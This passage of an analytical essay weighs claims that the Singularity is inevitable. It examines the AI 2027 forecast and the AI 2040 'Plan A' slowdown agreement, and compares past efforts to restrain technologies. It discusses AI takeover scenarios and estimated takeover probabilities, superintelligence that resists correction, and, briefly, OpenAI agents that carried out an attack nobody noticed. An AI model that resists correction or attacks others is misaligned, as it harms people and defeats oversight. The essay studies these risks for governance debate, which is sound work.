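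Kurzweil uses "Singularitarian" more broadly in *The Singularity Is Near*, to mean someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. This definition includes thoughtful spectators as well as activists.

### Whether talk of inevitability is an excuse

If the Singularity were destiny in Yudkowsky's sense, nobody could be to blame for it. Critics suspect that some people in the AI industry call it inevitable for this reason. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema magazine, James O'Sullivan accused the industry of manufacturing inevitability. He wrote that executives really mean "you can't stop us" when they speak of AI as a force of nature.

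O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, describes the same kind of loop that Merton did. Investors put in money because superintelligence seems near, researchers go where the money is, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own companies. Other kinds of AI then lose funding and researchers, and the prediction comes true because it attracted the resources.

This explains some of the speed of AI development, but not all of it. In 1982 Japan announced a ten-year programme to build intelligent "fifth-generation" computers, and the United States and Britain, afraid of falling behind, soon started large programmes of their own. The intelligent machines did not arrive. Investors could not have produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by believing in one, in the way that depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing it is unsound. O'Sullivan also argues that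 people have been promising human-level AI in about 20 years since the middle of the last century. That record looks like a weaker reason for doubt after the results of 2026, but his main point does not depend on it, because something can be near and still be a choice.

Meta's Alexandr Wang has since made this charge from inside the industry. In November 2026 he criticised "a particular form of lazy thinking" that treats superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left, according to India.com's *'Should not be okay with handover of society to AI'*. He thinks a good future is possible but probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path", TheWrap reported.

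*'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, in The Free Press Journal, points out that Wang does not say whether Meta is on that path. A company can use the need for everyone to change as an excuse for not changing first. In his defence, Wang said in another post, quoted by ETV Bharat, that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model for months to work on safety. A company that can delay a launch by itself has some control over the pace.

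The excuse confuses what one company can do with what all of them can do. Suppose five companies are trying to build superintelligence, and there is a 90 per cent chance that someone will succeed by 2032. If one company stops, the chance falls to 88 per cent, and if all five stop, it falls to 20 per cent. Each company can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would make little difference, but the five could change the outcome together, so they have a strong reason to seek an agreement.

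Many executives also say that they must build superintelligence before someone less careful does. This assumes that its effects would depend on who builds it and how, even if its arrival were certain. Someone who believes this cannot consistently claim that people have no control over the outcome.

The first of two good replies to the critics is that some trends do resist choice, at least for a time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer would need only a sixty-fourth as much after four years, so a fixed limit on computing power would restrict developers less each year. Thousands of researchers contribute to this trend and many publish their methods, so it would continue even if one of them refused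 to take part. Governments could slow it by cutting research funding, but that would be much harder than delaying one company's product.

O'Sullivan partly concedes this. He writes that further technological change is certain but that its direction is not. The remaining disagreement is about which changes are certain, and only evidence about each technology can settle that, including the record of earlier attempts to stop or redirect one. A claim of inevitability becomes testable once the speaker specifies what will happen, by when, and whose efforts to stop it would fail. "If American companies stopped for two years, Chinese companies would build it by 2032" may be false, but it is a serious claim that governments can investigate. The charge of excuse-making applies to claims like "It is coming whether we like it or not," which governments have no way to investigate.

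The other reply is that people cannot steer without forecasts. A safety method that takes five years to develop won't help with a system that arrives in two, and a treaty on data centres will fail if developers stop needing data centres before it takes effect. The builder of Popper's shelter also needs to know how strong the wind may be and when the typhoon season starts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that shared timelines can help people coordinate safety research and prepare regulation, but warns that forecasters and AI companies move in the same social circles and may make the same mistakes.

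This reply is right, but it supports only some uses of forecasts. The shelter's builder uses the weather forecast for what he cannot change and relies on engineering for what he can. With AI, the line between the two is unclear and differs from one person to another. A small company may be unable to change a rival's progress, while a government may be able to negotiate about it. *AI 2027* is a forecast, and *AI 2040*, a separate and later work by the same team, is a plan for what people should do. Presenting a single date for superintelligence to everyone as a fact would treat a government as if it had no more influence than the small company.

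## One team's forecast and plan: AI 2027 and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published both a forecast of the Singularity and a plan for it. AI 2027, the forecast published in April 2025, described how superintelligence might arrive within three years and end in disaster. AI 2040, the plan published in July 2026, set out what governments should do instead. Mostly the same people wrote both, so comparing them shows what forecasters need to add to a forecast to help people steer the Singularity.

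### AI 2027 and its record so far

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In 2027 its systems take over the work of building better AI, and superintelligence follows within the year. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues at full speed because of competition with China, and the machines wipe out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pauses long enough to regain control of its AI, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

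The team wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on existing trends, comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of companies and governments. They finished the race ending first, without aiming for any particular result, then added the slowdown ending to show something more hopeful as well. The race ending is therefore closer to a real forecast than the slowdown. They said their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that they were not recommending anything.

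*AI 2027* is named for the year its authors thought superintelligence was most likely to arrive, though many readers took the title to mean that they expected it by then. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and each of the next eight years 10 per cent, 2027 is the most likely year, but the total does not reach 50 per cent until 2030. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese consultancy, Kokotajlo thought when *AI 2027* was published that human-level AI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. The other authors' dates for a 50 per cent chance ranged from 2031 to 2035.

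Hamamoto reports that in August 2026 the team judged events to be moving about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. If that pace held throughout, the events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen between the spring of 2028 and early 2029. In an update early in 2026, though, the AI Futures Project wrote that coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo now gives even odds that machines will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with him for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

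This is a good record for a forecast that many people found far-fetched, but the team graded it themselves. They have also been able to grade only the early chapters, which are the easier part because they mostly extend trends in what AI can do. The two endings depend on what happens after machines take over AI research, and nothing so far has tested that.

### Plan A, year by year

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, written by six authors, recommends "Plan A", an agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. It presents the plan as another story, and Hamamoto's guide gives the main steps.

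By 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the American election. In 2029 the new president proposes that the United States and China end the race, and China accepts. Its leaders have been worrying about lost jobs, rogue machines, and what the United States might do to them if it built superintelligence first.

Neither government trusts the other, so they start with crude measures that each can check. Chipmakers and the owners of large data centres publicly declare what they have sold and bought, beginning with purchases of about $100 million or more. Analysts from many countries study the declarations, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training stops, though companies keep running the models they already have. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of the computing power used for AI. Most other countries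 then join them in a "Consortium".

Without the agreement, AI would have fully automated AI research in 2030. Instead, research restarts that year under four principles:

- Governments slow development whenever they need more time to be confident that it is safe.
- Companies publish nearly all their AI research, though customers' conversations stay private.
- Many companies in many countries are free to catch up with the leaders.
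- Governments keep the progress reversible.

Kokotajlo said in the 80,000 Hours interview that the third principle largely follows from the first two, because others can easily catch up with leaders who move slowly and publish their methods.

Reversibility is harder to arrange. The world's computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, companies could restart the race with ten or even a hundred times as much as before. The Consortium prefers to improve AI with bigger computers instead of better algorithms, because a government can destroy a data centre but nobody can take back a published method.

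To make destruction a real threat, each country builds its new data centres where the other could easily attack them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement fails, the United States and Canada will try to seize the Chinese centres, and China will destroy them to prevent this. The same applies in reverse in Mongolia. The authors call this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine, though the targets would be hardware rather than cities.

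Meanwhile, the economy grows by about 50 per cent in 2032. Fees on computing power and robots fund payments to every American adult of $45,000 that year and about $1 million in 2035. In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and developers stop making it more capable while researchers work on alignment with its help. By 2040 people have handed much of the running of the world to AI, and that year they cautiously resume work towards superintelligence.

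### Where the advice ends and the forecast begins

The AI Futures Project says that carrying out Plan A is a recommendation, while the effects that follow are predictions. Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, states the rule more exactly in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026): America makes only good choices, and everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when that is in their interest.

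The president's offer is therefore advice, but China's acceptance is a forecast, as are the inspectors' success, the economic boom, the loss of jobs and the progress in alignment. Someone who thinks China would refuse has a good reason to reject the advice, even if every other forecast is right.

The team wrote a story to put its own policy through what it calls "scenario scrutiny", which means trying to describe, in plausible detail, a world in which the policy succeeds. The team thinks most proposals for AI would fail this test, because their supporters would be unable to write the next step or would find side effects they had not admitted. Few people try it, because testing their own policy may embarrass their side, and testing a rival's is a lot of work for little gain.

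The idea "Use our lead over China for safety" looks less sensible when worked out in detail, because it does not specify what happens once the lead is gone. In the team's scenario, as Hamamoto summarises it, the president first seeks an agreement, but China insists on checking American compliance itself and the United States will not admit Chinese inspectors. The leading American company then pauses on its own. Its competitors catch up, China closes in, and the companies soon start again.

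This kind of scrutiny is good at finding flaws in a plan, but it is a poor guide to how likely the plan is to work. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the next year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break was. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone.

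### The other plans

The authors also sketch what might happen if the United States chose differently in 2029. The estimates below come from Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, except for the last column, which gives the range across five of the six. Hamamoto took the figures from a supplement to *AI 2040*.

| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
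|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified slowdown with China, and public research | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | America sabotages China's AI and uses the longer lead for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | America slows its own companies by law | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
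| S | Governments halt the most advanced AI for years | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. The last column is a forecast, and all five authors think Plan D, the race, is the most likely outcome. A government choosing between the plans needs the figures in the middle columns. By Lifland's estimates, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the risk of a takeover by about half a percentage point.

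Members of the team disagree widely about how dangerous the race would be. Kokotajlo gives humanity a 10 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D, while Ryan Greenblatt gives it 55 per cent. Their estimates for Plan A all lie between 70 and 81 per cent. Adopting Plan A instead would therefore raise the chance by at least 60 percentage points on Kokotajlo's view, but by at most 26 on Greenblatt's. People who are fairly hopeful about alignment can still prefer Plan A, but they should be less willing to make large sacrifices for it.

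Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent and compared it to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". Bostrom rejected that comparison for his own proposal, but Kokotajlo accepts it for Plan A and argues that every alternative is worse.

Plan B may gain more time than Plan C, but it could easily lead to war. The authors also fear that a government might carry out the sabotage and then skip the slowdown.

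Plan S is the closest rival to Plan A, and the team thinks it might be better. Governments would track most AI chips, stop large training runs and ban research into better algorithms, while people kept using existing models. Plan S is simpler than Plan A, so regulators would be less likely to get it wrong. The team still prefers Plan A because it expects any agreement to halt AI to collapse within about a decade. Researchers would have learned less about alignment by the time the race resumed, because they would have had no stronger systems to study. This argument is close to Bostrom's assumption that safety research goes faster once researchers can study the real system, and it is open to the same doubt.

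### How the agreement could decay

Plan A might also collapse. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan's authors, in their own analysis, give it a 48 per cent chance of breaking down or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were a constant 6 per cent or so a year, an agreement made in 2029 would be slightly more likely than not to fail by 2040.

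Alexander describes three ways in which going too slowly could ruin the plan. The simplest is that governments lose interest or quarrel about something else. The nuclear treaties START and New START lasted decades, but Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023 amid the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Countries could also cheat. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the rest.

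The third danger is that dangerous AI may come to need so little computing power to train that inspectors can no longer find the people training it. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed halved every eight months. If that trend continued, developers in 2040 would need about 1/90,000 as much as in 2029. The Consortium would have to slow the trend greatly while making every advance public, which may be the plan's weakest technical point. Publication could reduce the rewards for finding better algorithms, since no company could keep them secret, but university researchers have always published good ideas without expecting to profit from secrecy.

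### Objections to Plan A

Much of the criticism concerns politics. Semafor objected that the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which world leaders put aside greed and personal interest. Kokotajlo does not really dispute that its chances are poor. In Axios' *First look* (2026), he defended recommending what would be good "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

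He is right that low odds do not make a recommendation bad. If Lifland's figures are correct, Plan A would be well worth pursuing even with a 5 per cent chance of success, provided that trying it did not make something worse more likely. But *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) also calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for", and that claim needs an argument that the politics could work.

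Friedman criticizes Plan A on the grounds that two countries can fear the same danger and still be unable to agree, because each cares about who comes out ahead. Plan A offers China access to American research and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Better inspections would not help, because checking whether a country is keeping an agreement doesn't give it a reason to want one.

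He also thinks the authors treat America as if one person ran it. Private companies own the labs, Congress controls spending, courts would hear the lawsuits, and the Senate has to consent to treaties. This weakens the rule that America makes only good choices. A team advising a president can reasonably write a story in which the president takes its advice, but this plan also requires hundreds of people with opposed interests to take it, and to keep taking it after the next election.

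The threat to destroy data centres could also backfire. Nuclear weapons deter a first strike partly because enough of them would survive to strike back, but a data centre in Mongolia would not survive an attack. In a crisis or a false alarm, either side might therefore act first. Friedman adds that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests and might not agree to host the targets.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted online, objects that the agreement has no real procedures for making decisions. The gap is serious because each country would regulate its own companies. If American regulators judged a new system safe and Chinese regulators did not, publishing the research would let both sides see the problem, but someone would still have to decide whether training went ahead.

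Other critics doubt the economics. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, suspects that growth of 50 per cent in a year is "science fantasy" and notes that even 50 per cent over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. The authors admit that their growth numbers are uncertain. If growth is much slower, governments will have less money to share out, but machines will probably have replaced fewer workers too. Slower growth would barely weaken the case for a slowdown, which depends on the danger of superintelligence.

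Even if the numbers are right, the outlook for workers is bleak. In the current version, the employment rate falls from 52 per cent in 2033 to 17 per cent in 2038. Kokotajlo expects people to feel very rich, in new homes built by robots, but he also calls the social changes "bewildering and scary". Most of the money goes to Americans, while people elsewhere receive an average of $9,000 in 2035. The authors do not think this is fair and call it a concession to political reality. Almost everyone would depend on payments from governments that no longer needed their work, the situation Kulveit and colleagues warn about. Spreading AI across many companies and countries would help, but would not restore the bargaining power workers have now.

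AI 2040 asks critics to judge Plan A against the best existing plans, "if they can find any", rather than a fantasy in which nobody has to make hard choices. Alexander likewise calls it a floor. When a politician proposes to ban data centres or to cut safety rules in order to beat China, voters can ask where the proposal would lead and whether that outcome would be as good as Plan A's.

This is a fair answer to people who accept that superintelligence is coming and suggest nothing, but not to someone who thinks the plan would not work, because a critic can show that a plan would fail without offering another. Friedman also offers an alternative. He would start with limited inspections, crisis hotlines and joint tests for specific dangers, and would write laws that could survive a change of leaders. The result might eventually resemble Plan A, but nobody would have to agree to all of it at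 once.

The team has since moved some way in this direction. In August it wrote that it might be better to start with domestic regulation and extend it to other countries later. Among other things, it suggested making companies spend perhaps 70 per cent of their computing power on serving outside customers. The change suggests that scenario scrutiny works best when people outside the team do some of it. How much a country can achieve by slowing down alone is a separate dispute.

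### Whether AI 2027 changed what it predicted

Millions of people read AI 2027, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and one of them was JD Vance, the American vice-president. tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'* reports that he said all of it seriously worried him. A forecast with such readers might help to prevent what it describes, but it might also help to bring it about if officials concluded from its story of a race with China that America had to win one.

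Neither the slower pace since publication nor the growing support for a slowdown is good evidence that the warning worked. Most of the authors expected progress to be slower than in the scenario, so they would have predicted some delay even if nobody had read it. According to Hamamoto, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in late July 2026 asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI research. Plan A had come out that month, but so had the news of the Hugging Face attack, which gave the employees a strong separate reason to sign.

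Historians face the same problem with older warnings. In October 1983 President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of missiles. The diary entry is not enough to conclude that the film led to the treaty, because he had disliked nuclear weapons for years and the Soviet Union had a new leader by then.

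Better evidence would be a memo or diary in which an official gave AI 2027 as the reason for a specific decision, preferably one made before the events of 2026 supplied other reasons. Researchers could also compare officials who read it early with similar officials who did not. Public evidence so far shows that powerful people read the scenario and worried about it, but not that they acted differently as a result.

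Plan A's influence may be easier to trace. Kokotajlo told the Washington Post, as quoted by tportal, that a president will one day panic about AI, and that he hopes ideas like Plan A will be part of the public debate by then. Many people besides his team have proposed a slowdown, so a treaty alone would be weak evidence of his influence. The evidence would be much stronger if the two governments started building data centres in Canada and Mongolia so that they could threaten to destroy them.

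## Whether a technology's course has been changed before

Plan A would have governments hold back an extremely valuable technology for about ten years. Past cases suggest this is less hopeless than technological determinists think, who argue that someone will build whatever can be built. But the clearest success came under conditions that AI only partly meets.

### What determinists claim

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of the automation company Mechanize, argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever it chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't stop it from reaching the bottom.

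Their main evidence is that separate inventors often arrive at the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium without knowing of each other. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials.

Simultaneous invention shows that no single inventor is indispensable, but not that a society can't refuse an invention, since Hall and Héroult both lived in countries that wanted cheap aluminium. The Aztec example also shows how much timing matters. The Aztecs might have developed steel eventually, but in 1519 they had no steel, guns or ocean-going ships, and this helped a small Spanish force, aided by many local allies and a smallpox epidemic, to destroy their state.

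Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed a weaker claim, the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom argued that even if people neglect a line of research for a long time, general progress will make it easier until a tiny effort is enough. The conjecture would be false if some possible technology were too hard ever to develop, or if people could develop it but never did.

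Bostrom's conjecture leaves open when capabilities arrive, in what order, and what people do with them. A ban with a 3 per cent chance of failing each year would have about a 40 per cent chance of lasting 30 years, but only a 5 per cent chance of lasting 100. Even if the conjecture is true of the banned technology, 30 years might be long enough to learn how to make it safe.

Barnett and his co-founders also accept that delay is possible. They think it would be a mistake because they expect full automation to bring great wealth and longer lives. They invite readers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, replies in *Technocalvinism* that total determinism is false and that people can choose which technologies to speed up.

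### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described why it is hard to change a technology's course. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his argument that people can control a technology in its early stages but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow", because businesses and habits have grown up around the technology.

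The record since then is better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine may be poorly understood, but chemists already know what its exhaust gases do. Even nuclear power, which Collingridge thought showed the dilemma most clearly, has a good safety record, because a few competent organisations run the plants with several layers of protection. The article cites a projection of about 4,000 early cancer deaths from Chernobyl. By comparison, pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

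The article also identifies three kinds of risk that are harder to manage: those that work in newly discovered ways, those that depend heavily on how people respond, and those that come from broad, loosely defined capabilities. AI poses all three. Regulators usually address a technology's harms only after it has spread, as they did with car exhaust, and this works only if the damage is gradual and reversible.

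Collingridge advised keeping options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A hospital that trains its staff to work without an AI system, for example, can drop the system if it turns out badly. This approach would help much less against a superintelligence that resisted correction.

### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted people to act before genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics caused harm. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) argued that these technologies could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, an engineered germ can multiply into billions. Joy also expected that small groups would need only knowledge to misuse these technologies, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information.

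He considered defensive shields and rejected them. Nanomachines that patrolled the natural world like an immune system, for instance, might attack it. That left relinquishment, or giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He admitted that inspectors would have to examine commercial laboratories and computer networks, and that companies would resist. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations, even if they suffered greatly for it.

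In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted most of Joy's fears but not his remedy. He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as a single project, because it results from many industries making things smaller. He also argued that giving up whole fields would deny treatments to the sick and drive the work underground, leaving the expertise only to the least responsible people. In The Kurzweil Library's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, he added that stopping these technologies would take a totalitarian system and would prevent people from developing defences.

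Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Engineers would agree not to build machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Any machine that did copy itself would have to get its instructions from a secure central server, so a stray one could not multiply. Both Joy and Kurzweil therefore thought people should give something up, but they differed on how much.

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences work, because he thought viruses did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers and networks did good. But defenders learned from thousands of viruses, none of which could kill everyone. The first engineered plague or superintelligence might kill the defenders before they could learn from it.

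### How often people hold back

Katja Grace, who led the large survey of AI researchers, argues that restraint in developing technology is common. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists valuable technologies that she thinks have advanced much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Some of this restraint did harm. She writes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year.

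She also thinks economic forces are weaker than determinists suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, lists many abandoned weapons in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog. They include radioactive "death dust" and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that countries built and forget the ones they didn't. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases, though he says many need further analysis.

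Some of these cases will probably not survive closer scrutiny. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a feeling that petrol engines were more masculine, but poor batteries explain it at least as well. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, under which someone must have expected to gain a lot from a technology and given it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. The delay to penicillin fails this test because nobody decided to hold it back. It is evidence against the determinists, since it shows that profit and need do not always bring a technology quickly, but it doesn't help someone designing a treaty.

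### Five attempts

**Atomic energy.** In 1946 American officials proposed an international authority that would run all the dangerous parts of nuclear work, from uranium mines onwards. Cheating would have been easy to recognise, because any country with its own uranium plant would be breaking the rules. Bernard Baruch took a version to the United Nations that added punishments no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither side yielded, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Joy cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought that Baruch's punishments doomed the plan but that Stalin would almost certainly have refused anyway.

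*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply to Joy published in May 2000, cited the spread of nuclear weapons as proof that relinquishment fails. But only nine countries have them today, whereas President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. By Maas's count, countries started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Diplomacy failed to prevent an arms race between the two leading powers, but it helped to limit how many other countries acquired nuclear weapons.

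**Biological weapons.** The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries, and most countries later joined a treaty opened for signature in 1972. Joy called the American decision a "shining example of relinquishment". The decision also served the country's interest, because the weapons would have been hard to invent but easy for poorer enemies to copy.

The treaty did not require routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that officially made medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its leading scientists defected in 1989.

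This case is awkward for Kurzweil as well as for Joy. The treaty was fine-grained: it banned weapons but allowed medical research, so the Soviet Union could disguise its weapons programme as medical work. Joy had noted that a ban is harder to verify when the forbidden work resembles the permitted work. A narrow ban sacrifices less than a broad one, but it may be much easier to evade.

**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. One fear was that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. The following February about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules. The rules required stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous and postponed the most dangerous ones.

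The main American funder of medical research turned the rules into guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw money from laboratories that broke them. Companies mostly followed them voluntarily. No serious harm appeared, officials soon relaxed the rules, and by 1982 patients could buy insulin made by genetically altered bacteria. Scientists had paused some experiments for seven months and accepted extra precautions for several years. This episode is the best example of Kurzweil's kind of relinquishment, but it required far less of people than Plan A would.

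**Chemicals that destroy ozone.** In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed in Montreal to halve production of the main CFCs, and later agreed to end it. The governments reported their production and trade, restricted trade with countries that stayed out of the agreement, and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch.

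Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and together they have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

**Edited babies.** In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, a change they could pass on to their own children. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few of them with exceptions. A journalist and He himself revealed his work, and no inspector had caught it, so others may have done the same in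 secret.

Grace finds it notable that countries have refrained from genetically modifying people without any explicit agreement, although doing so might make the countries more competitive. Barnett and his co-founders reply to a similar point about cloning that its advantages would take decades to appear, so a single generation of restraint proves little. Their argument is also fair when applied to edited babies, and the restraint there is already under some pressure. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos.

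Four conditions seem to have helped, though the cases met them unevenly:

| Attempt | Visible harm | Substitute | Few producers | Checkable compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Yes | No | Yes | Probably | Never adopted |
| Biological weapons | Some | Other weapons | No | No | Widely accepted, but one huge violation |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Safer experiments | At first | Partly | Short pause, then rules |
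| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost complete phase-out |
| Edited babies | Little | Embryo screening, for most couples | No | Poorly | One known offender so far |

Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most. But the atomic plan failed even though the destruction of Hiroshima was widely known and very few countries could have built a bomb. Visible harm is evidently not enough when a weapon has no substitute and the two sides distrust each other.

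### How frontier AI compares

AI has caused visible harm, but so far on a small scale. The attack on Hugging Face did not kill anyone, and it resembles an early warning about CFCs more than the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. A much larger accident might persuade governments to act, but they might not be able to reverse the damage.

Whether AI has a substitute depends on what people want it for. Barnett and his co-founders argue that restraint works only where a substitute is nearly as good and costs nearly as little, and that nothing else could do what full automation would. But existing models are a substitute for superintelligence. They would be good enough for many businesses and patients, though not for a government that feared its rival would get something stronger.

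Grace's more basic answer is that if superintelligence would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else, it would be useless to them, and no economic force would push them to build it. The incentive comes from believing that it can be controlled or that the danger is far enough in the future. Evidence about alignment could therefore change the incentive. The atomic bomb was different because a government could expect to own one and survive.

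Few companies make advanced chips, but a growing number make AI models. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm that sells the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Production of these chips is at least as concentrated as the CFC industry was. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning, and let anyone download it, so no government could recall it.

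Compliance can be partly verified. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Kokotajlo's team thinks inspectors could find nearly all existing chips. But the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months despite American export controls.

AI has no equivalent of the air samples that exposed the illegal CFCs. Inspectors could know where the chips are without knowing what they are being used for, and a dangerous training run may look much like a harmless one. OpenAI did not notice its own agents' attack until the victim reported it, so a foreign inspector could easily miss something similar.

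Maas adds that countries have found it easier to abandon projects that would take many years, might never pay off and earned nothing on the way. This suggests AI would be harder to abandon than a giant bomb, which is worthless until somebody finishes it, because each new AI model brings in money that helps to pay for the next. But the same income might make a halt easier to accept, because companies could go on selling the models they already had.

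## Steering by speed: pauses, pacing and agreements

A company that stops training new models can keep selling the ones it has, but its rivals may use the time to overtake it. In 2026, AI companies, their employees and the American and Chinese governments all took steps that could slow development. So far these steps have delayed particular projects by weeks.

### Why companies that would rather slow down may race

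Suppose two companies are close to building superintelligence. Each values its own success at 100, its rival's success at 40 and a catastrophe at 0. If both are careful, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent and each is equally likely to finish first. If both race, they are still equally likely to finish first, but the risk is 40 per cent. If only one races, it certainly finishes first and the risk is 25 per cent. On average, the outcomes are worth this much to a company:

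| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 63 | 30 |
| Company races | 75 | 42 |

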